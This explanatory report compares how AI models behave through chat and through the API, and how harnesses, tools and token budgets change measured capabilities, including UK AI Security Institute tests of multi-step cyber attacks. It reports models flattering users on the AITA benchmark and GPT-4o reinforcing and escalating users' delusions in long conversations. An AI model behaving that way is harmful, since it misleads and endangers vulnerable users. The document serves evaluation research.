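Many debloating studies rely on a more indirect measure, the number of gadgets in a program. Gadgets are short pieces of the program's machine code that an attacker who has already found a way to divert the program can string together into an attack. Having fewer gadgets supposedly makes this harder, but Brown and Pande (2019) object in *Is Less Really More?* that an attacker does not need many gadgets, only the right ones.

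Researchers used two tools to debloat 13 software packages, four of them at three levels of severity, for a total of 21 cases. The number of gadgets fell in every case, but in four cases the remaining gadgets could perform kinds of operation that the original set could not. The most heavily trimmed version of libcurl, a data transfer library, had 40% fewer gadgets than the original. Yet those gadgets could perform 10 of the 11 kinds of operation that a practical attack requires, compared with 9 for the original.

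New gadgets appear because the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, rearranges the remaining code when lines are removed. On ordinary PC processors, an attacker can also start execution in the middle of an instruction, so a small shift in the bytes produces different gadgets. The new gadgets are a good reason to doubt the gadget count, but a weaker reason to doubt debloating itself. Debloating did shrink the range of available operations in the study's nine small Unix programs. It also moves gadgets, so an attack written for the original program will often fail on the trimmed one.

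A more practical worry is that the program needed the deleted code. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight debloating tools with careful trimming by hand. Two of the researchers independently trimmed 11 programs, each down to one job such as decompressing files, and agreed on nearly all the lines to remove. They could count errors for seven of the tools.

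Four of those decide what to keep wholly or partly by watching the program run on test cases. Depending on the tool, they removed an average of 29% to 73% of the lines that the hand-trimmed versions kept. The worst single result was 94%, for sed, a program that edits text by following commands. The other three tools use static analysis, which works out from the code what could run. They removed almost no functions that the program needed, except in the program date, where two of them removed 48% and 37% of the needed functions. But on average they kept 77% of the functions that should have been removed.

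Much of the code that the test-driven tools deleted handles rare emergencies. In mkdir, which creates directories, one tool removed the lines that report an error when the operating system cannot create the directory. None of the tests triggered this failure, so the lines looked unused. A tool named Blade removed the check that stops rm from following a directory's links to itself and its parent. When Blade ran its tests on the altered rm, the program deleted the test environment's directory of basic commands and crashed the process.

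Removing only part of an unused function can be dangerous too. One version of the compression program gzip was trimmed and meant to only decompress files, but it still contained some of the compression code. When someone tried to compress a file with it, the program deleted the file and produced no output.

Code that never runs in normal use may still be necessary. Amin Azad and colleagues also relied on recorded use, so they may have deleted some code of this kind. To limit the damage, they replaced the deleted code with markers that stop the application and log the call, so it does not carry on in a broken state.

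### How far the comparison holds for AI models

The studies above apply directly to the routing, tools and filters around a model, because these are ordinary software. A tool that a provider has switched off for chat users but kept on the server is disabled code.

The comparison is looser for the model itself, but some of it carries over. Connecting a model to a new tool is a little like adding the library that supplies a missing call, and an untried prompt may work like the diary's master password. The closest parallel is perhaps sed. Bilal and colleagues trimmed it to one option, which runs a file of editing commands, but they had to keep 92% of the program because the file can contain any command that sed understands. A chat window also accepts any text, so restricting users to chat does not by itself make much of the model inaccessible.

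A programmer can often establish that code is unused, but nobody can do this for a model's abilities. *Sok* (Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani, 2024) surveyed 48 publications on debloating. Six of the tools rely on static analysis alone, and they find unused code by tracing a call graph, which is a map of the functions that can call each other, or a similar map of dependencies. The trace can have gaps because some programs choose which function to call only while they are running. The software that runs a neural network also has a call graph, but it is essentially the same whether the model is writing a poem or an exploit. In both cases, the software multiplies numbers by the weights, applies some fixed functions and repeats this layer by layer. Some networks use only part of their weights for each token, but those parts are not labelled by ability.

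Dead code has no exact counterpart in a network either. Under the temperature rule, every token has a probability above zero, so a language model could produce any possible text, including a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has discovered. This does not show that the model can hack, because a generator of random letters could produce the same text. It makes sense to ask whether any path leads to a function in a program, but for a model one has to ask how likely a behaviour is and how much work it takes to make it likely.

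Removing an ability from a model also differs from deleting a function from source code. A developer who deletes a function can see exactly which lines are gone, though the consequences are sometimes surprising. A model's abilities share the same weights, so removing one means changing weights that other abilities also use, and then testing what else has changed.

Durmaz could report that 52% of the vulnerabilities were in dormant code because he had a list of vulnerabilities and a way to check which functions applications call. Nobody has a complete list of what a model can do, so nobody can calculate what percentage of its capabilities are latent.

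## How the same model behaves through chat and through the API

Researchers can send the same input to a model through two interfaces and compare the answers, even without a full list of the model's capabilities. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and found that chat and API answers differed in accuracy, flattery and caution, though not always in the same direction.

### Nine benchmarks, asked twice

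Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran the main comparison. They tested seven chat systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash at a fast and a thinking setting. For each, they chose the API model whose name and documentation matched best.

The questions came from nine standard benchmarks. Six test general abilities such as school science, arithmetic and working out what a pronoun refers to. BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes about people, and AA-Omniscience asks hard factual questions from fields such as law and health. AITA measures sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It uses posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's readers sided with the author, the post is paired with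 a version rewritten so that the author is at fault. A model fails the pair if it tells both authors that they did nothing wrong.

Besides turning off memory and most tools, the researchers used software that waited until every chat window and API connection was ready and then sent the question to all of them within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to fall between the two measurements. They asked every question five times on each surface, removed the formatting from the answers and scored both sets with the same program. The main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes all 200 BBQ questions running in a single session. This probably made little difference, because the researchers repeated BBQ on two products with separate chats and got nearly the same scores (83.1% instead of 84.0% for Claude Haiku).

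On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through chat (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. API answers were also more repeatable. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through chat.

These averages combine very different results. Of the 63 comparisons (seven systems on nine benchmarks), 42 showed a statistically significant gap, and the API did better in 40 of those. Both exceptions involve GPT 5.3 Instant, which scored 93.9% in chat and 91.5% through the API on BBQ, and about 3 points higher in chat on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short scene.

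AITA produced the largest gap, 28.4 points for Claude Haiku. Haiku sided with both authors in about 27% of the pairs through the API and about 56% in chat. AITA's average gap was 11.9 points, and excluding it lowers the overall average from 3.4 points across nine benchmarks to about 2.3 across the other eight.

The next largest gap, 19 points, is harder to interpret. On WinoGrande, the pronoun test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API but only 75% in chat. The standard error that Wang and colleagues report implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 11 points across runs. Chance differences from question to question would produce a standard deviation of about 4 at most. So some of the chat runs were probably much worse than others, which suggests that something about the product changed between them. The chat product might have been answering without its usual reasoning,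 but that would not fully explain the gap, since GPT 5.4 still scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning switched off.

Because many of the systems had similar scores, small differences between API and chat scores often changed their order. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by API score and by chat score, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. It was 0.11 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects on which all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Someone choosing between Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku for WinoGrande-style questions would prefer Sonnet based on the API scores (92.4% against 87.3%) but have little preference based on the chat scores (88.3% against 89.0%).

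The paper compares moving from the API to chat with downgrading to an older model, which is a little misleading. The differences are similar in size. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost an average of 5.0 points in chat, while GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning off differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark through the API. But the newer model did worse than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks, so downgrading would have raised most of the scores.

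### Trying to reproduce chat through the API

If the gap between chat and the API came from settings developers can copy, an evaluator could make the API behave like chat and test through the API instead, which is much cheaper. Wang and colleagues tried this by adjusting system prompts, sampling settings and the amount of reasoning.

For five of the seven systems, the researchers used system prompts that had circulated online as the hidden instructions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They warn that these texts may be incomplete or out of date. Adding the prompts lowered agreement between API runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the 94.8% measured in chat. But the average accuracy gap between the API and chat barely changed. The paper reports a gap, regardless of direction, of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The gaps printed for the 45 individual comparisons average 3.8 and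 4.2 points, so the paper must have calculated its averages differently.

They did make a large difference to some individual scores, as these examples show.

| System and benchmark | API (%) | API with approximate system prompt (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, AITA | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
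| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

For GPT 5.4 on AITA, the approximate prompt brought the API score close to the chat score, so the hidden instructions may well explain that gap. For Claude Opus, the prompt moved the API score away from the chat score, and for Gemini it moved the API score past it. The strangest result was on HellaSwag, where the prompt lowered GPT 5.3's score by about 25 points, yet ChatGPT did better than the plain API. Either ChatGPT was using a different prompt, or something else in the product offset the loss.

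The sampling settings mattered much less. The researchers tested four models on BBQ and HellaSwag at several temperatures and several values of a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, and no setting changed accuracy significantly. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight tests, where GPT 5.4's HellaSwag score rose from 92.1% at low effort to 94.4% at high effort. Turning reasoning off had a larger effect, lowering its score on the same questions to about 86% or 87%. An evaluator who cannot tell whether a chat product reasoned before answering therefore lacks fairly important information.

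### Conversations that encourage delusions

Benchmark questions need only one answer each, but people often talk to chatbots for much longer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with 14 per model through chat and 14 through the API. A third model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its opening messages include one from a user who believes their thoughts determine where elevators stop, and another from a user who suspects a plot behind redacted vaccine contracts. For the chat conversations, research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand.

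Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and referring them to help). They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model and surface | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
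|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as in chat. GPT-5 scored higher in chat, but the difference of 0.31 is smaller than either standard error, so it may well be chance. GPT-5 also showed less protective behaviour in chat. That difference is larger but still uncertain, because there were only 14 conversations on each side. Testing only the API would have shown that GPT-5 scored about 85% lower than GPT-4o for harmful behaviour, but in chat, where most people used these models, it scored about 69% lower.

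The gap for GPT-4o also narrowed as the conversation went on. Through the API, the model reinforced delusions and escalated strongly from the start. In chat it began more cautiously but got worse, and after about turn 15 the two were roughly level. One assistant noted that GPT-4o in chat calmed the user and recommended professional help during the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7. A test that stopped after a few messages would therefore have exaggerated the difference between chat and the API and made the chat version look safer than it was.

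The grading was far from exact. The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and whoever pasted the messages into ChatGPT knew which interface they were grading. But GPT-5 also graded all the conversations, and its scores showed the same overall pattern.

OpenAI described the API models in this experiment as the ones behind ChatGPT, and intended them for this kind of testing. The gap may be due to ChatGPT switching models. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and the researchers found no indication that the API did the same. If ChatGPT was switching models, some of the more careful replies labeled GPT-4o came from a different model.

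The API model also changed over time. The researchers compared their GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with mid-August results on the same 14 openings, taken from SpiralBench, the public benchmark they had adapted. GPT-5 graded both sets. The August replies contained roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, while the October replies contained much more protective than harmful behaviour. Both sets were requested under the name gpt-5-chat-latest, which, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever version ChatGPT is currently using. GPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same period.

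GPT-5's behavior changed far more over two months than it differed between chat and the API. If one had been tested in August and the other in October, the effect of an update could easily have been mistaken for a difference between the two. Sending the requests at the same time, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Refusals and warnings

People often expect providers to make their public chat products more cautious than the API. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual Standards* with 100 questions and statements about religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive subjects such as violence and drugs. During one week of October 2025, they sent each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both chat and the API. They then compared each pair of answers to see which was more "moderated", a term that covers outright refusals, warnings, evasions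 and missing information.

The researchers conclude that the chat products consistently moderated more than the API. The strength of the evidence depends on who judged the answers. The table gives the number of statements, out of 100, for which each judge found one surface more moderated than the other.

| Judge | Gemini, API more | Gemini, chat more | ChatGPT, API more | ChatGPT, chat more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
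| Two of the researchers | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

The human judges saw almost no difference. Chance could easily produce a split of 6 to 4 or 3 to 1 even if the model were equally cautious through chat and the API, and GPT-4o's counts are not statistically significant on a simple sign test. Only Claude Haiku's verdicts showed a large effect, but on the ChatGPT answers they matched the human judges' verdicts only 14% of the time.

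The researchers also trained a smaller program to recognize moderated text and used it to label each answer separately. It classed 82% of the chat answers and 58% of the API answers as moderated, which seems to support their conclusion. But these figures combine opposite results from two products. The program labelled more ChatGPT answers as moderated in chat (86%) than through the API (26%), but more Gemini answers as moderated through the API (89%) than in chat (78%).

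Some of the disagreement arises because it is hard to decide what counts as moderation. An answer can give all the requested facts and surround them with warnings, and judges may reasonably differ about whether that is a restriction. Length also complicates the comparison, because a longer answer has more room for both information and caveats. ChatGPT's chat answers were about twice as long as its API answers (2,752 characters against 1,389), while Gemini's were shorter in chat. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they included no harmless statements, so their data cannot show how much chat and API answers differ in style on subjects that need no caution.

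The difference in answer length is clearer evidence than the judgments about moderation. It shows that the same question got noticeably different answers through chat and through the API, whether or not either provider had a stricter policy for chat.

### Downloaded weights and personality tests

Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves know exactly which network produced the answers. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, on their own servers as part of a larger study of moderation in 13 languages. They also sent the same statements to DeepSeek's API through connections in 12 countries, but they did not test DeepSeek's chat app.

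Partial, evasive or heavily qualified answers made up 26.8% of the API responses and 23.2% of the local ones. Outright refusals were slightly rarer through the API, at 3.5% against 4%. The paper's abstract and conclusion wrongly describe the local copy as more moderated, but the results section and its chart show more moderation through the API. The difference was much greater for statements about religion in China, where the API moderated 41.4% and the local copy about 24%.

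This result suggests that DeepSeek's service adds some caution absent from the weights, particularly on subjects that are sensitive in China. But only the local model's version is known, because the researchers reached the API under the name deepseek-chat, which does not specify one. They also left both sides at their default settings, which may have differed. Factual accuracy was similar, with two AI judges agreeing that an answer was factually wrong in 6.87% of local cases and 6.38% of API cases.

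A smaller comparison also found chat less restrained than the API. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave language models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian. They treat the scores as patterns in the models' answers and do not claim that a model has a personality. For the seven models with answers from both the API and ordinary chat apps, the API answers were less hostile and aggressive. The researchers had thought one might expect the opposite, because chat products may have stronger safety restrictions.

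The chat and API tests differed in more than the interface. Fifteen volunteers collected the chat answers from their own apps, which had memory functions, and most of them had used these apps for work or study for more than six months. The API prompt asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the chat prompt asked for an accurate answer that matched the model's "state". Hostility was also the area where the chat answers most closely followed the volunteers' own answers, with a correlation of 0.85. Stored information about the users could therefore have raised the hostility scores, although such a correlation can also arise because some scales run higher for everybody. The identity of one model is also unclear, since the paper calls it GPT-5.6 Luna in some places and GPT-6 Luna in others.

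### Whether a gap reveals a hidden capability

When a model answers a question correctly through the API but incorrectly in chat, the difference shows that the chat product conceals an ability only if both run the same network. Outsiders could not confirm this for any of the chat products above. A provider might use a later version in one place, or save money by storing the weights less precisely (called quantization), which can change a model's answers. If chat runs a weaker network, the API's better answer is not evidence that the chat network has the same ability.

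Even when chat and the API use the same network, the largest differences between them are mostly in what the model tends to do rather than in what it can do. In 44% of the AITA pairs in chat, Claude Haiku either told the author who was at fault that they were, or at least avoided siding with both authors. It was evidently able to disagree with people in chat, but it did so less often than through the API.

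Most of the ability tests were too easy to reveal much. On ARC, a school science test, the systems averaged 99.0% through the API and 98.6% in chat. They can do the task on both surfaces, and the 0.4-point difference could come from formatting. We can't infer anything from such scores about much harder tasks, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software.

How often the answers change between runs helps to interpret the gaps. When GPT 5.4 took the pronoun test in chat, two runs agreed only 77.5% of the time. It sometimes got the same question right and sometimes wrong, so its ability was unreliable in chat but not hidden. Claude Opus's answers on BBQ were almost perfectly repeatable on both surfaces, with agreement above 99%, yet it scored 97.1% through the API and 93.7% in chat. On a test of 200 questions, it consistently got about seven more wrong in chat. Someone who asked those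 questions only in chat could repeat them many times and hardly ever see the better answer. Because BBQ tests stereotyping, the gap may again reflect a tendency, but a hidden ability would produce the same pattern.

AA-Omniscience comes closest to a test of ability on which scores can still improve. The fast version of Gemini scored 63.1% on this test of factual knowledge through the API and 53.3% in chat. The scoring leaves out questions that a system declines to answer, so part of the gap may arise because the model attempts hard questions more readily in one interface than in the other.

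None of these experiments was designed to measure the most a model could do through either chat or the API. They used one wording of each question and averaged the results. Wang and colleagues also switched off the tools that ordinary users have, as far as they could, which made the comparison fairer but the chat products less realistic. With web search on, a chat user might well do better on the factual questions than a developer using the bare API.

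Whatever the cause of the gaps, these results still show that neither chat nor the API is a reliable stand-in for the other. An evaluator who used the API to estimate how often Claude Haiku flatters people in chat would have got about half the true rate. A company that tried GPT-4o in ChatGPT before building a companion app on the API would have seen much less of the harmful behaviour than its customers might.

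## Tools, harnesses and computing budget: what a model does with more equipment

The researchers who compared chat with the API turned off most tools and averaged the answers. Developers who want as much as possible from a model instead put it in a harness with tools and memory and let it run for longer.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, using the harness that the organisers use for every company's models. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100%, which no model had done before (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

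### How a harness works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of possible actions, reads the reply, carries out the action the model chose, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The loop runs until the model finishes or the budget runs out. The harness changes the text that goes into the network and what happens to the text that comes out, but it doesn't change the weights.

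Tools do work that the model does badly or cannot do at all. The harness describes each tool to the model, runs the tool when the model writes a request in the right format, and returns the result. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) discusses an early example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model 26 times its size, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. It did not get significantly better at translation, even with the translation system.

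Newer models can make their own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, released in September, played the puzzle games in a harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote a program to find a path, added others for combat and the patrols' movements, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

A model keeps no text between requests, so the harness has to resend whatever the model still needs. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the harness has to shorten the history. It can drop the oldest part, replace it with a summary, or let the model keep notes. Each method fails if it loses something the model needs later. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize's 2026 competition with an approach that avoids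 this loss. It stores everything the model has seen and done, and the model searches the record with code.

Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds only occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 99.4%. But the harness has to pick out the right attempt. That is easy if the task provides a check, such as tests for a program. Otherwise the harness might take the most common answer, which fails if the model usually makes the same mistake, or train a second model to rate the attempts. Attempts are also often far from independent, as with Claude Opus's nearly identical answers to the stereotyping questions.

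A harness can also use the result of one attempt to improve the next, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop. In late 2025, a refinement system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, at about $30 a task. The best commercial model without such a system, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, according to ARC Prize. The two scores came from different models, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

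Longer reasoning gives the model more steps before it answers, so it can work out an intermediate result and then use it. This helps most with problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic. It helps less if the harness discards the reasoning before the model's next action.

Finally, a harness can divide a job among several copies of a model. Parsel, for example, has one model break a programming problem into small functions and another write several versions of each, then searches for a combination that passes the tests. Davidson and colleagues report that it solved 25.5% of the problems in a set on which two earlier systems solved at most 14.5%. But one copy may pass a mistake to the next or lack information that another copy has.

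### Two harnesses for the same puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with people, so a model that keeps rediscovering the rules loses points even if it wins. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The model had already completed a Pokémon game in another harness, and OpenAI investigated the low score.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and replaced old history with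 a summary, a method it calls compaction. With this version, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, replied that it uses one approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. By September it was publishing results from both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter uses compaction and preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on non-public games and the cost of each run.

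| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, although low effort did worse than none. It made hardly any difference in the adapter, where there was little room left for improvement.

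ARC Prize changed both features together, so its scores don't show how much each contributed. But the adapter still raised a model's score by 61.5 points with reasoning switched off, when there should have been little reasoning to preserve. So the way the adapter handles the rest of the history probably matters a lot too.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize's testing policy is to report the two scores separately and label each with the harness used.

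The labels matter because the choice of harness can change which model looks best. In the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table that gives one score per model without naming the harness, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Argon at 97.46%. The same table shows a 92-point gain in two months, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 to 99.95% for GPT-6, but the first figure matches a Standard score and the second an adapter score. In the Standard harness alone, the gain was about 55 points.

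Setting up the task well also seems to matter in ordinary use of GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the model solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. He considered it highly useful to people who could arrange the work so that these misjudgments did not matter.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

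A 10-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the amount of extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement.

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation *C*, and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
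2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same *C* when it has the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training computation that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

Toolformer's training took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations and GPT-3's about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Toolformer did better than GPT-3 on some benchmarks, so its gain there is equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. This is a lower bound because nobody knows how much larger than GPT-3 a model without tools would have to be to match Toolformer.

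| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | more than 20 on facts, maths and dates | about the same |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | from about 2 to more than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many benchmarks | up to 10 times |
| An agent that searches over possible actions | more than 10 on programming problems | about 80 times |
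| 100 attempts, with a trained model choosing the best | more than 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times |

With the agent in the fourth row, GPT-3.5 scored higher on programming than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompting, so a developer could in effect get the next generation's programming score early by paying much more for each answer. Most of these enhancements are cheap to set up, and any fine-tuning they require typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

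Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and do not have high confidence in any single one. The gains depend heavily on the task. Toolformer's gain on translation was 1, meaning no improvement, and the gains from step-by-step reasoning were smaller in a later set of models. A gain of 20 on one benchmark therefore doesn't make a model equivalent to one with 20 times the training, because the model with more training would usually be better at many other tasks too.

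The measure cannot be applied when a harness lets a model do something entirely new. One group connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting system could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. A bare language model cannot do this, however large it is, so *C*′ does not exist. Some of the abilities evaluators most want to know about are of this kind.

### METR's attempt to measure the gap

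METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the effect of harnesses to learn how much an evaluation might underestimate a model that somebody else later improves. The work is part of its guide to evaluating autonomous AI. METR tested several versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, writing programs and answering hard questions with a web browser. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

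The original GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks in a simple harness that could run code. The June 2023 version, which had that training, completed 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at every step while a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two popular harnesses of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

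METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It cautioned that it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service and had not tried many obvious techniques. It added that OpenAI may have put less work into dangerous tasks than into ordinary ones, which would leave more room for improvement on the dangerous tasks. However, METR had chosen tasks of a difficulty likely to reveal differences between these agents, which supports its conclusion.

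An 8-point gain is much smaller than the 36 points that GPT-6 Astra gained at maximum effort from a change of harness. One likely explanation is that METR was adding to a harness that already worked fairly well, while ARC Prize's Standard harness lacked something that OpenAI had trained its models to use. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on the first harness as well as on the model, and a small gap may only mean that the first harness was decent.

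### Larger budgets for longer tasks

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but newer models can make use of far more. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated computer network called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into and work through. No model AISI tested could finish without a budget of at least 30 million tokens, 60 times METR's limit.

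Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A low score on long tasks may therefore reflect the budget rather than the model's ability. AISI found faster progress from one model to the next when it used larger budgets, so an evaluator who keeps the budget constant for years to compare models fairly may underestimate both the latest model's capabilities and the rate of progress.

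AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company's network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computation the models could use, so each tenfold increase in budget added about the same amount. This trend must end once a model completes every step, but the researchers saw no plateau in the range they tested, where stopping at any budget would have underestimated what the models could do.

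AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' hacking abilities (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that more computation raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software development.

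However, a small budget does not always hold a model back. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens in its suite of shorter hacking tasks, the longest of which would take a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. The main limit on the suite's estimate of their ability is the supply of harder tasks.

Spending more does not make up for a bad harness. GPT-6 Astra's most expensive run, at nearly $50,000, produced one of its lowest scores. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy, so enforcing that limit would have meant stopping every run early. A report that gives only the budget omits how much of it went to repeating work the model had already done.

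### Whether the harness adds the ability

A harness may add ability instead of revealing it. ARC Prize excludes custom harnesses from its official leaderboard for this reason, because it wants to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who built a system for a particular task. The Decoder describes a test carried out with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handcrafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the apparent skill at the first game must have come from the people who designed the harness.

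The Provider Adapter is harder to dismiss in this way, because keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history are general features that contain no hints about any game. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, and ChatGPT and Codex also retain it, so one could equally say that the Standard harness removes an ability. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself and found an even larger effect.

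Keeping the harness fixed and changing the model shows how much the model contributes. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6%, both at maximum effort. These scores come from different sets of games, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two sets differed by only 5.5 points in the official harness. METR likewise found that replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness improved the score about as much as OpenAI's training of GPT-4 had. The Next Web's headline is therefore half right. The harness accounted for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, scored far below both figures with the same two features.

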